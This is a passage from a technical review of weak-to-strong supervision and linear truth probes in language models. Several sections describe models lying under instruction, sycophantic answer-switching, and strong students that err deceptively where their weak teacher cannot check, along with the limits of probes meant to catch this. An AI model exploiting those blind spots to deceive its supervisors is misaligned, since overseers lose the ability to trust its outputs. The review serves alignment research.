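| School biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
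| School chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| Natural sentence endings (HellaSwag) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

The HellaSwag losses are weak evidence about truth, since the test measures whether a model picks the most natural ending. The TruthfulQA results are more worrying, because a new direction computed from 50 TruthfulQA questions raised accuracy by 38 to 45 points in the same models, so the science direction missed most of the available gain. Armstrong and colleagues interpret the new direction as separating careful answers from overconfident ones. If so, it may partly reflect the wording of TruthfulQA's correct answers, and might not help much with confident, correct answers elsewhere.

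The format of an answer matters too. When the Armstrong team used the science direction to choose among five freely written answers to trivia questions, accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% from the model's default answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 46.7%. The calibration answers were short phrases, but the generated answers were often full sentences, and the direction no longer separated good answers from bad ones at the final token.

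In another test of generalisation, Long and colleagues instructed models to deceive by assessing statements incorrectly. The 8B Llama chat model's accuracy on simple statements fell from 97% to 10%, so it mostly followed the instruction. Gemma-2 2B scored between 49% and 57% on every dataset under this instruction, so it neither assessed statements accurately nor reliably gave wrong answers.

Long and colleagues trained probes on 8B and 9B models and found that they could predict the instructed answer under honest, neutral and deceptive prompts. But a probe trained on deceptive prompts could be detecting either the instructed answer or the truth, because if every answer must be wrong, one label is the reverse of the other. A cleaner test would be to train the probe on honest prompts and apply it to deceptive ones.

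Results for deception also vary between datasets. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) trained probes on a 3B Llama model using five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets (sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear). The sycophancy datasets formed two clusters, and probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them. They also had the model answer as characters such as a "spin doctor" and a "whistleblower", found the main directions in which the characters' activations differed, and trained probes on just three of these directions. This improved most transfers between datasets but made the probes somewhat worse on the dataset they were trained on.

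Even in large models, a probe trained on one kind of lie can be worse at detecting another. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) found that, in a 70B model, a probe trained on instructed lies detected uninstructed lies with an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on uninstructed lies. There was almost no loss when a probe trained on uninstructed lies was tested on instructed ones, with an AUROC of 0.999.

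### The truthfulness spectrum

Ying and colleagues argue that these mixed results don't show that models have many unrelated notions of truth. Their "truthfulness spectrum hypothesis" holds that a model's activations contain some directions that track truth across many domains, some that track it in several, and some that track it in only one. A probe trained on a single domain finds a blend of these directions, so it may transfer badly even though a more general one exists.

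One study used datasets covering five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. For example, "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is a fictional truth. Another dataset contained sycophantic lies. To create it, a model answered science questions, then answered them again after a user claimed expertise and stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, that counted as a lie. The main experiments used Llama-3.3 70B, with replications in models as small as 3B.

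Probes scored AUROCs above 0.95 on the domain they were trained on. Those trained on one of the five kinds of truth also transferred well to the other four, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on statements made after an instruction to play a dishonest person. A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. The 8B Llama model showed a similar pattern.

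Ying and colleagues also looked for both general and domain-specific truth directions. To find general ones, they trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. The best of these directions had accuracies between 0.85 and 1.00, depending on the domain. After removing the general directions, they trained probes on individual domains. These probes were accurate on their own domain but close to chance on others, which is hard to explain if there is only one truth direction.

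The angle between two probes is a poor guide to whether they will transfer. Ying and colleagues got much better predictions from a similarity measure that takes the test data into account:

similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the two probes' weight vectors, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer performance, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This helps explain the Qwen 1.5B result above, where the science and biology directions were nearly perpendicular but the science direction still raised biology accuracy by 20 points. However, the measure needs a probe trained on the target domain, so it can't predict transfer to a domain that has no labels.

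The same limitation applies to the general direction. Ying and colleagues found it using labelled examples from every domain in the test, and they warn that new kinds of deception may still escape a broadly trained detector. Someone using a small model as a supervisor would need varied labels to find the direction, and it might still fail on kinds of questions those labels don't cover.

Probes trained on ordinary truths detected sycophantic lies better in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B (AUROC 0.74 for both) than in the chat versions (0.59 and 0.62). Chat training seems to move sycophantic lies further from other falsehoods, although it didn't hurt the probes' transfer to negations in Bao and colleagues' 70B model.

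### True, false and neither

A two-label probe must classify every statement as true or false, even when the model has no information about it. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested how often this causes problems in 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their data covered cities, medicines and word meanings, and included statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

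The method trains three classifiers, one each to separate true, false and "neither" statements from the rest. Each classifier scores every token in a sentence, and training concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens in the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia." The method then combines the three scores into probabilities. It also uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate. A set with more than one label indicates uncertainty.

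For comparison, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave ordinary two-way probes a similar way to abstain. These probes still often confidently labelled the invented statements true or false, transferred poorly between topics, and in some settings did worse than asking the model. The three-way probe transferred best. Its directions for "true" and "false" were far from exact opposites, whereas the usual single-axis probe treats them as exact opposites.

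The "neither" classifier may merely detect unfamiliar names. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) shows that linear probes could predict whether a model had seen an entity in pretraining, with AUROCs above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters and weaker results in smaller ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need checking against more natural gaps in knowledge.

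Even a detector of unfamiliar names would be useful in a weak supervisor, because it could be used to withhold labels that would otherwise be guesses. But it would miss errors about familiar names, such as when a small model represents Sydney as the capital of Australia.

### Activations compared with outputs

There is little reason to probe a small model's internal representations if its answers are just as accurate as the probe. Researchers often tune the probe carefully but use a simple prompt to get the answers, which can bias the comparison in the probe's favor.

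Armstrong and colleagues found that activations did much better than output probabilities on questions of fact. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the direction beat output probabilities by 10 to 32 percentage points on the science questions. On TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy was 28.7% using output probabilities and 80.4% using the direction. In Qwen 1.5B, the direction detected correct science answers with an AUROC of 0.693, against 0.578 for output probabilities. The advantage didn't extend to choosing sentence endings in HellaSwag. Even with a direction computed from HellaSwag examples, accuracy rose by only 6 points in Qwen 1.5B, and it fell by 5 points in Gemma 2B and 16 in Llama 1B.

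The output baseline in these experiments showed the model one answer at a time and scored each by the probability of its text. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) calls this cloze scoring. It penalises correct answers that are worded unusually, and it doesn't let the model compare the options. The alternative is lettered scoring, where the model sees all the options and picks a letter.

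Software can also produce a bad output baseline. A common method shows a model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and uses the probability of "True" as the score. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) found that a widely available library reads this probability even when the model is about to write something else. An 8B Qwen model's most likely next token was an answer letter for 496 of 500 exam questions. The resulting scores for the 4B version had an AUROC of 0.423 on the exam questions and 0.185 on trivia, low enough that almost any probe would beat them.

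It's also misleading to compare a probe's AUROC with the model's accuracy. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered "yes" every time it had to judge whether a conclusion followed from its premises, which gave it an accuracy of 50%. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", which needs no training, had an AUROC of 0.887, so most of the information had reached the output and the model was using a bad threshold. The probe's advantage also depended on model size. In a 0.6B model, the direction that the output used separated the classes 75% as well as the best probe direction, while in a 4B model the two were indistinguishable. The probe's larger advantage in the smaller model is one of the better arguments for probing very small supervisors.

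Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, made the output baseline much stronger. They combined the answer, its length and format, the text of the prompt, token probabilities and the consistency of repeated answers, and trained a classifier on all of these. They then measured how much adding hidden states improved it. One task asked 7B and 8B models to recall official identifiers for cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and the classifier had to detect fabricated ones. The other used multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. This table gives the AUROCs:

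| Model and task | Outputs | Hidden states | Both | Share of remaining gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 14% |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 17% |

Li and colleagues summarise the AUROC gains from hidden states as about 0.004 on identifiers and 0.039 on multiple choice. The identifier gain looks small mainly because the baseline was already near 1. As a share of the distance between the baseline and a perfect AUROC (last column), the gains were about equal on both tasks. The identifier task was also unusually easy for the baseline because the same identifiers could appear in the training and test data. For Qwen, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983.

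*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also found that hidden states help little in predicting whether an answer will be correct. They added 2.4 percentage points to the best baseline built from the prompt, which was within the noise, but added 7.4 points when predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up. The difference is plausible because the model has to compute whether to refuse, but correctness is "a relation between output and world that the model need not represent".

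Activations should have a clearer advantage over output scores when a model is being deceptive. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), a direction fitted on ten questions that Gemma-2 9B could answer identified the concealed correct answer with an accuracy of 0.82 when the model was instructed to deceive. Adding more questions barely improved accuracy. But a weak supervisor normally isn't deceptive, so this advantage is more relevant to probes on the strong model. For an honest small model, a well-chosen output score can rival a probe, so any study that proposes a probe should report both.

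### Use and coverage

An accurate probe shows only that the activations contain some correlate of truth. Bao and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the probes were creating the signal by themselves by giving Llama-3.1 8B random weights. Probes on the random model had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. But this doesn't show that the trained model uses the signal when it answers.

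To test whether a model uses its representation of truth, researchers have to change the activations. Marks and Tegmark ran the 13B model on two prompts that differed only in whether the last statement placed Chicago or Toronto in Canada. They copied activations from the true version into the false one and measured how far the model's answer shifted towards "TRUE". Copying activations from the end of the statement had a clear effect. This is good evidence that the location matters, but copying a whole activation also transfers everything else stored there.

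Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad pushed activations along each probe's direction and compared the effects on the correct word and a random word. The standardised difference was 0.44 for the three-way probe and 0.16 for the mean-difference probe. Ying and colleagues found that most domain-specific directions slightly increased the 8B model's preference for correct answers, while the general direction slightly reduced it. The model may therefore not rely on the direction that detects falsehoods most widely.

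A supervisor doesn't need this kind of evidence, since a correlate of truth produces good labels as long as it continues to track truth. But it is hard to know when it will stop. Bao and colleagues suspect that truth probes partly track what people widely believe, because models learn from human text. Truth and common belief nearly always agree on ordinary facts, so the usual datasets can't separate them.

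We also have no reason to expect a probe to give a useful signal on questions the small model can't answer. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose statements their models were very likely to understand, and the lie-detector study fitted its direction on questions the model could answer. Those choices make sense for finding a truth direction, but they leave out the questions where people would most want a supervisor. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the hidden-state probe did 2.5 points worse than the best prompt baseline on questions about obscure subjects. A probe still returns scores for such questions, and they may look as confident as its scores for easy ones.

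## What training on weak labels alone achieves

Probing a small model is worthwhile only if the probe helps a strong model more than the small model's ordinary predictions would. Those predictions already help considerably on some tasks. In the first experiments, strong models trained on them nearly always outperformed the small models that produced them. On the task closest to real alignment work, however, they recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap between the small model and a strong model trained on correct labels.

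### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They tested the models on three kinds of task. The language tasks were 22 datasets of yes-or-no questions on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. In the chess puzzles, the model read the moves of a game and had to give the best next move. For reward modelling, it had to predict which of two ChatGPT responses a person had preferred.

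| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence term in the loss |
| Chess | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps | Teaching through intermediate models |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the conversations |

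Larger students had a higher PGR on the language tasks but a lower one on chess. The chess result suggested bootstrapping, in which a weak model teaches a slightly larger one, which then teaches a still larger one. Bootstrapping with two intermediate models raised PGR on chess, especially for the largest students. It helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

The reward-modelling result is the most worrying because developers use reward models to train assistants. Extra training on the text of the conversations added 10 to 20 points of PGR. Also stopping training at the best point, which requires correct labels to identify, raised PGR to between 30% and 40%.

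### Copying the teacher's mistakes

A student that fits its teacher's labels perfectly can only match the teacher, so weak-to-strong training works only if the student fails to fit some of them. In the reward-modelling experiments with large gaps between teacher and student, the student's accuracy often started falling well before it had seen all the training data once.

Burns and colleagues found that the student's rate of agreement with its teacher was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, which shows that the student copied some of the teacher's errors. For example, if a teacher is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, they must share a wrong answer on at least 10%. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Another model's errors may be hard for pretrained models to learn from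 limited data.

Collecting more weak labels could remove this protection. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites distillation experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even with a large capacity gap.

Burns and colleagues tried to reduce copying with an auxiliary confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own current answers:

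L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability that the answer to question x is "yes", and f_w(x) is the teacher's. The student's hardened answer, f̂_t(x), is 1 if f(x) exceeds a threshold t and 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's probability moves away from the target. Training with this formula is equivalent to training on a single blended target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x).

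Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9. Plain training pulls the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.65, so the student keeps its answer but becomes less confident. With α at 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.825. α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of the run, so the teacher has some influence before the student's answers start to count.

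For the weakest teacher and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students also copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes, and in a few cases agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels they had trained on. When the student was small, the loss did slightly worse than plain training. It strengthens whatever answer the student leans towards, right or wrong, so it depends on the student already leaning towards correct answers. That may be why it gave a negative PGR on the yes-or-no reading questions used by Lang and colleagues.

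The method also needs outside information about the proportion of "yes" answers. Burns and colleagues set the threshold t so that exactly half the answers in each batch counted as "yes", which makes sense only because they had balanced their datasets. Setting t this way made little difference on most datasets but helped a lot on a few. For other data, they suggest estimating the proportion from the teacher's predictions, but a biased teacher would give the wrong estimate.

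### Choosing which labels to use

One way to avoid copying the teacher's mistakes is to train only on labels the teacher is confident about. Burns and colleagues kept the most confident 5% to 20% of labels in each class. This helped when the teacher was only about 60% accurate, but stopped helping when its accuracy reached around 70% to 80%, even though the teacher's confidence was usually a good guide to its accuracy.

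The likely problem is that the labels the weak model is confident in mostly cover easy questions. In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on the test set as a whole, but on hard puzzles they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse, which suggests that even perfect labels for easy cases may not be enough to teach a model the hard ones.

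Lang and colleagues instead base the choice on whether their classifier predicts that the student can answer the question. The classifier gave a probability of 99.6% for a question about whether unregulated cell division causes cancer, and 13.4% for one that proposed "acid snow" as the name for what forms when certain gases dissolve in rain. When the probability is below 80%, the student trains on the weak label, after the method blends in a little of the labels given to similar questions.

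With a GPT-2 teacher, this raised PGR from 21% to 35% on commonsense reading questions and from 4% to 15% on the yes-or-no ones. On the science questions, with a better teacher, it raised PGR from 45% to 71%. Removing the classifier lowered PGR on the science questions to 63%, and removing the blending lowered it to 67%.

The correct labels used to train the classifier don't have to come from the same subject as the test. When Lang and colleagues trained it on commonsense reading questions, the student reached 90.7% on the science test, compared with 88.1% from plain training. A large set of checked answers in one field could improve weak supervision in another, provided the student's internal representation of its own knowledge carries over.

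### Unfamiliar data and several teachers

Weak supervision is most useful on new problems, but the teacher's labels are likely to be worst there, and the student can end up less accurate than its teacher, as with the degraded photographs. Jeon and colleagues also found that weak models trained from different random starting points varied much more in accuracy on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. A student with several teachers could therefore gain a lot by learning from the most accurate one.

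The RAVEN method trains the student on a weighted mix of the teachers' predictions and learns the weights along with the student. Early in training, the student might give all the weight to whichever teacher happens to resemble it, so RAVEN starts with equal weights and uses only examples on which every teacher agrees. Even without correct labels, the student usually learned to give the most weight to the most accurate teacher. Depending on the task, RAVEN improved results on unfamiliar data by 33% to 57% relative to the best competing method.

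RAVEN cannot detect a mistake that all the teachers make. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a version of this for students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels. Comparing teachers reveals how their errors differ but not the error they share, and the shared error can change which weights are best. A small set of correct labels can determine the best weights, and how many labels are needed depends on the number of teachers rather than on the size of the student's representation.

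### Similarity between teacher and student

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to a teacher's usefulness, because the student may ignore some errors and learn others. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the largest error lies in a direction the student can represent.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a related pattern in language models. They paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained each pair on 15 of the original language tasks, using the confidence loss. Before training, they measured how similar the two models' answers were:

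similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the models give the same answer if each samples its answer from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies as the real ones would agree. For yes-or-no questions, unrelated models with accuracies of 70% and 80% agree 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. If the real models agree 81% of the time, their similarity is (0.81 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62) = 0.5. The calculation needs correct labels only for expected agreement, which depends on each model's accuracy.

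Students improved more on tasks where they were less similar to their teachers, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflects the gap in accuracy, because a student that starts far behind its teacher on a task has more to gain and also agrees with it less. After controlling for that gap, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity explains about 12% of the remaining variation, compared with 72% of the total before the adjustment. Nobody has shown that making a teacher less similar to its student, while keeping it equally accurate, would produce a better student.

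The pattern may arise because the teacher supplies knowledge the student lacks, rather than only drawing out what the student already has. To separate these two effects, Goel and colleagues also trained each strong model on correct labels, then looked at the test questions that either the teacher or this correctly trained model got right, but not both. The student correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that only the correctly trained model got right, and it can't have learned those answers from its teacher. It also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that only the teacher got right, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge from the teacher.

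That second figure probably overstates the teacher's contribution. Two copies of a strong model trained on different labels will make somewhat different mistakes, so the student would have got some of these questions right with any teacher. A fairer measure would subtract the student's accuracy on the same questions before training.

If teachers do supply knowledge, the usual ceiling is too low. These are the average accuracies across all pairs and tasks:

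| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak teacher | 79.2% |
| Student after training on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Strong model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Right if either the teacher or the correctly trained model is right | 89.2% |

PGR computed from these averages is 46% with the usual ceiling and 33% with the combined one. Nobody knows how to reach the combined ceiling, since that would require knowing which model is right whenever they disagree.

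The gains may also shrink over time, because a model learns less from another model's labels when both make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

### Fairness, robustness and privacy

People want more from a supervised model than accuracy. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, tested whether a 410-million-parameter student could surpass a 14-million-parameter teacher in fairness, robustness and privacy. They ran the experiment with no extra training objective, with one for the teacher only, and with one for both models.

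| Extra objective | Fairness | Robustness to changes of style | Robustness to attacks | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Teacher only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

*"Yes" means that the student surpassed its teacher.*

In some of the "no" entries, students still improved when their teachers did. The extra objective raised the teacher's accuracy on deliberately altered text from 71% to 78%. Its student also improved but remained less accurate than the teacher. Students of fairer teachers made fairer predictions about people's incomes than before, but they were no fairer than their teachers.

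Privacy, by contrast, improved little in the student when only the teacher received privacy training. Pawelczyk and colleagues gave each model the beginning of an email from its training data and measured how much of the rest it could reproduce. Training the teacher for privacy cut the share it reproduced from 18% to 14%, but the student's share fell only from 45% to 44%. When the student received privacy training too, its share fell to 26%, still well above the teacher's.

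This makes sense because fairness and robustness concern how a model responds to inputs, and labels are examples of such responses. Privacy, however, depends on what a model has memorised from its own training text. The student trained on different emails from the teacher, and larger models memorise more, so learning from a privacy-preserving teacher gave it little protection.

### Behaviour where the teacher is unsure

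A student could follow the preferences its teacher taught it where the teacher can check, and ignore them elsewhere. *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by giving students two conflicting goals. A weak model taught a stronger one to prefer harmless responses. In one version, training also pushed the student further towards the harmful response whenever the student already preferred that response. In a more realistic version, the student also trained on 4,000 examples of helpful responses, since being helpful sometimes conflicts with being harmless.

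Yang and colleagues counted a question as known to a model if, after training on correct labels, the model gave the correct response a probability of at least 0.75. They then found the questions that the student judged correctly without the conflicting goal but wrongly with it. Their "deception score" is the share of these new mistakes that fell on questions known to the strong model but not to the weak one.

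The scores were mostly around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 with the weakest teacher. They rose as the student became stronger relative to its teacher. The same pattern appeared when students learned from the teacher's choices without its probabilities. Adding an intermediate teacher lowered the scores, but training only on the teacher's correct, confident labels did not.

Mistakes scattered at random can also produce a score above zero, though Yang and colleagues treat any such score as a sign of deception. If 40% of the questions are known only to the strong model, random mistakes would give a score of about 0.4. With one teacher, however, they found that the score grew faster than the share of these questions as students got stronger, which is some evidence that the mistakes weren't random.

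If the student makes more mistakes on questions its teacher doesn't know, that isn't evidence that it was tracking what the teacher knew. The teacher's labels on those questions are more often wrong or uncertain, so training on them does little to counter a competing goal. Keeping only confident labels could make this worse by removing those questions from the harmlessness training. In either case, the student would make more mistakes on them even if it didn't represent the limits of its teacher's knowledge.

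Yang and colleagues also tested for the effect without a conflicting goal. Compared with models trained on correct labels, the weakly supervised students again made many of their mistakes on questions whose answers only the strong model knew. The researchers acknowledge that bad labels could explain this result just as well as deception. Either way, the practical problem remains, because the teacher is least able to detect mistakes on questions it can't answer.

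### Critiques instead of labels

A weak model may give useful advice about an answer it couldn't have produced. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model answer a question, a 3.8-billion-parameter model criticise the answer, and the larger model revise it. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following detailed instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions.

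The gain was larger when the strong model had 16 attempts and needed only one to be correct. In that setting, critiques raised the success rate on the science questions from 83.8% to 90.4%. But a user without the correct answers wouldn't know which of the 16 attempts to accept.

Some of the improvement probably came from the chance to revise. Jin and colleagues also tried deliberately bad critiques, choosing where possible ones that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. On the instruction test, the success rate over 16 attempts was 88.0% with these, 90.8% with ordinary critiques, and 77.8% with neither critique nor revision, so most of the gain remained even when the critiques were bad. On the science questions, bad critiques removed the gain. Asking the strong model to revise without a critique would be a better baseline.

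Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to answer as they would after a useful critique, without seeing one. Average accuracy on the instruction test rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The method keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct, so it too depends on an outside source of correct answers.

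A strong model can also learn from how training changed a weak model, rather than from the weak model's overall ability. *Allspark* (2026) describes a method that rewards the strong model for text to which the weak model assigns a higher probability after reinforcement learning than before. The method needs both versions of the weak model and access to their probabilities.

### What labels leave out

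Weak labels can include some information about the teacher's uncertainty. When the teacher labels an answer 0.6 instead of 1, the student trains on that lower confidence. But the label reflects only the teacher's output, and the teacher's activations may better indicate whether the answer is right.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, used activations to choose which weak labels to keep. They trained a small neural network to predict, from the teacher's last-layer activations at the end of its answer, whether the answer was correct. They trained it on one set of exam questions with known answers, then used it to select labels on five other multiple-choice tests. These are the average accuracies for two teacher-student pairs:

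| Training | OLMo 1B teaching 13B | Qwen 0.6B teaching 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Weak labels with the highest output confidence | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| Weak labels chosen from activations | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

For the OLMo pair, random weak labels give a PGR of 83%, even though they improved the student by less than a point. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure recovery starting from the student's score before training. By that measure, random labels recover 12% and labels chosen from activations recover 96%. The Qwen student gained most of the available improvement from random labels, which left much less for better selection to add.

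The comparison with output confidence isn't quite fair, because only the network was trained on labelled exam questions. Putting five worked examples in the teacher's prompt made its confidence more useful and raised the OLMo student to 77.9%. A classifier trained on the teacher's outputs with the same labelled questions might do better still. The network also transferred poorly between kinds of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

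Selecting labels this way can remove a wrong answer but doesn't provide the right one. For a yes-or-no question, the user can reverse a label that the activations mark as probably wrong. With more options, the user needs a signal that compares them, such as the truth direction that Armstrong and colleagues used on TruthfulQA. By their scoring, their 8-billion-parameter model's most probable answer was wrong for most of the questions, even though its activations could distinguish most of the right answers. A student trained on those most probable answers would have received mostly wrong labels.

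## When theory says a student can beat its weak teacher

Selecting labels removes some of a teacher's errors before training, but students often beat their teachers without it. Most theorists attribute this to the student's internal representation. The student won't learn errors that its representation can't easily express. The simplest version of the argument uses little more than Pythagoras' theorem.

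### The misfit inequality

Suppose two questions have the correct answers 1 and 0, so the truth is the point (1, 0). A teacher answers 2 to both, which puts it at (2, 2). The student can give any answer to the first question, but its representation forces it to answer 0 to the second. It can therefore reach only points on the horizontal axis, and the closest of these to the teacher is (2, 0).

The teacher's squared error is 1² + 2² = 5, and the student's is 1² + 0² = 1. The squared distance between student and teacher is 0² + 2² = 4, which equals the difference between their squared errors. The student copied the teacher's mistake on the first question but avoided the one on the second because it couldn't express it.

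Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general version, with one coordinate for every possible question. They call the squared distance between student and teacher the misfit. Their result requires the functions available to the student to form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two functions in the set is also in it. The set must contain the truth, and the student must be its closest member to the teacher. Then

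teacher's squared error ≥ student's squared error + misfit

To see why, let a be the arrow from the student to the truth and b the arrow from the student to the teacher. Because the set is convex, the student could move a fraction λ of the way towards the truth and stay inside it. Its squared distance from the teacher would then be

|b − λa|² = |b|² − 2λ(a · b) + λ²|a|²

where a · b multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The student is already as close as it can get, so this can't be smaller than |b|². That means 2(a · b) ≤ λ|a|² however small λ is, which is possible only if a · b is zero or negative. The arrow from the truth to the teacher is b − a, so the teacher's squared error is

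|b − a|² = |a|² + |b|² − 2(a · b) ≥ |a|² + |b|²

In the example, a is (−1, 0) and b is (0, 2), so a · b is 0 and the two sides are equal. They can differ if the set has an edge. If the student's first answer can't exceed 1.5, the student stops at (1.5, 0), with an error of 0.25 and a misfit of 4.25. It then beats the teacher by 4.75, more than the misfit.

Convexity holds when training changes only a model's final linear layer, since a blend of two linear functions is linear. Without convexity, the student can do worse than the teacher. For example, a student that could choose only between (1, 0) and (3, 3) would pick (3, 3) because it is closer to the teacher, and its error would be 13.

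The requirement that the student can express the truth is harder to check. Keep the teacher at (2, 2) and the student on the horizontal axis, and move the truth:

| Truth | Teacher's error | Student's error | Misfit | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 5 | 4 | −4 |

In the last row, the teacher is right about the second question, but the student can't express the correct answer. Li and Cai give the exact rule for students of this kind. The gain is the squared size of the part of the teacher's error that the student can't express, minus the squared size of the part of the truth that the student can't express.

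The misfit is 4 in every row, and it is the only quantity we can measure without correct labels. Li and Cai construct two cases that look identical without labels, although the same teacher helps the student in one and hurts it in the other. Any procedure for telling the cases apart without them must be wrong at least half the time in one of the cases. Correct labels make it possible to distinguish them. The number of labels needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gain, so detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many.

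Charikar and colleagues found that the gain nearly equalled the misfit on artificial tasks. They then used small models to teach MolBERT, a larger model pre-trained on molecules, to predict chemical properties. The inequality implies that a student's error should be at most its teacher's error minus the misfit, so they picked the student with the lowest limit. This student was the best on two of three datasets. But on one of those two, which measured how readily molecules dissolve in fat, all eight students exceeded their limits. The best had an error of 1.07 against a limit of 0.90. The full theorem allows for this with extra error terms, which account for a student that cannot represent the truth exactly and for a finite number of labels. In practice, the inequality is better for ranking students than for guaranteeing their accuracy. Using it also requires correct labels to compute the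 teacher's error.

The theorem applies to numerical predictions measured by squared error, but truth labels are usually either true or false. Mulgund and Pabbaraju have since extended it to a broader family of error measures.

### When the student can copy every mistake

If the student could reach any point in the plane, the closest point to the teacher would be the teacher itself, so the misfit would be 0 and the inequality would not guarantee any gain. The set would still meet the conditions of being convex and containing the truth. But the assumption that the student is as close as possible to the teacher on every question can fail, because training only makes it match the teacher on the training questions. A large model can do that in many ways that give different answers elsewhere.

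Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove that a student can fit every label from its weak teacher, including the wrong ones, and still do well on new examples, even when the teacher is barely better than guessing. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. The student's features include all of the teacher's, so it could imitate the teacher exactly. But as the amount of data and the number of features grow together, the student's accuracy on new examples approaches 100% if it has enough weak labels, and 50% if it has too few.

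This works because the true label depends on a direction along which the student's features vary a lot. To fit the teacher's errors, the student makes tiny adjustments along a huge number of minor directions, and these nearly cancel out on a new example. The student's score is then λ times the true signal plus random noise, and its accuracy is

accuracy = ½ + arctan(λ) / π

A λ of 0.1 gives 53%, a λ of 1 gives 75% and a λ of 10 gives 97%.

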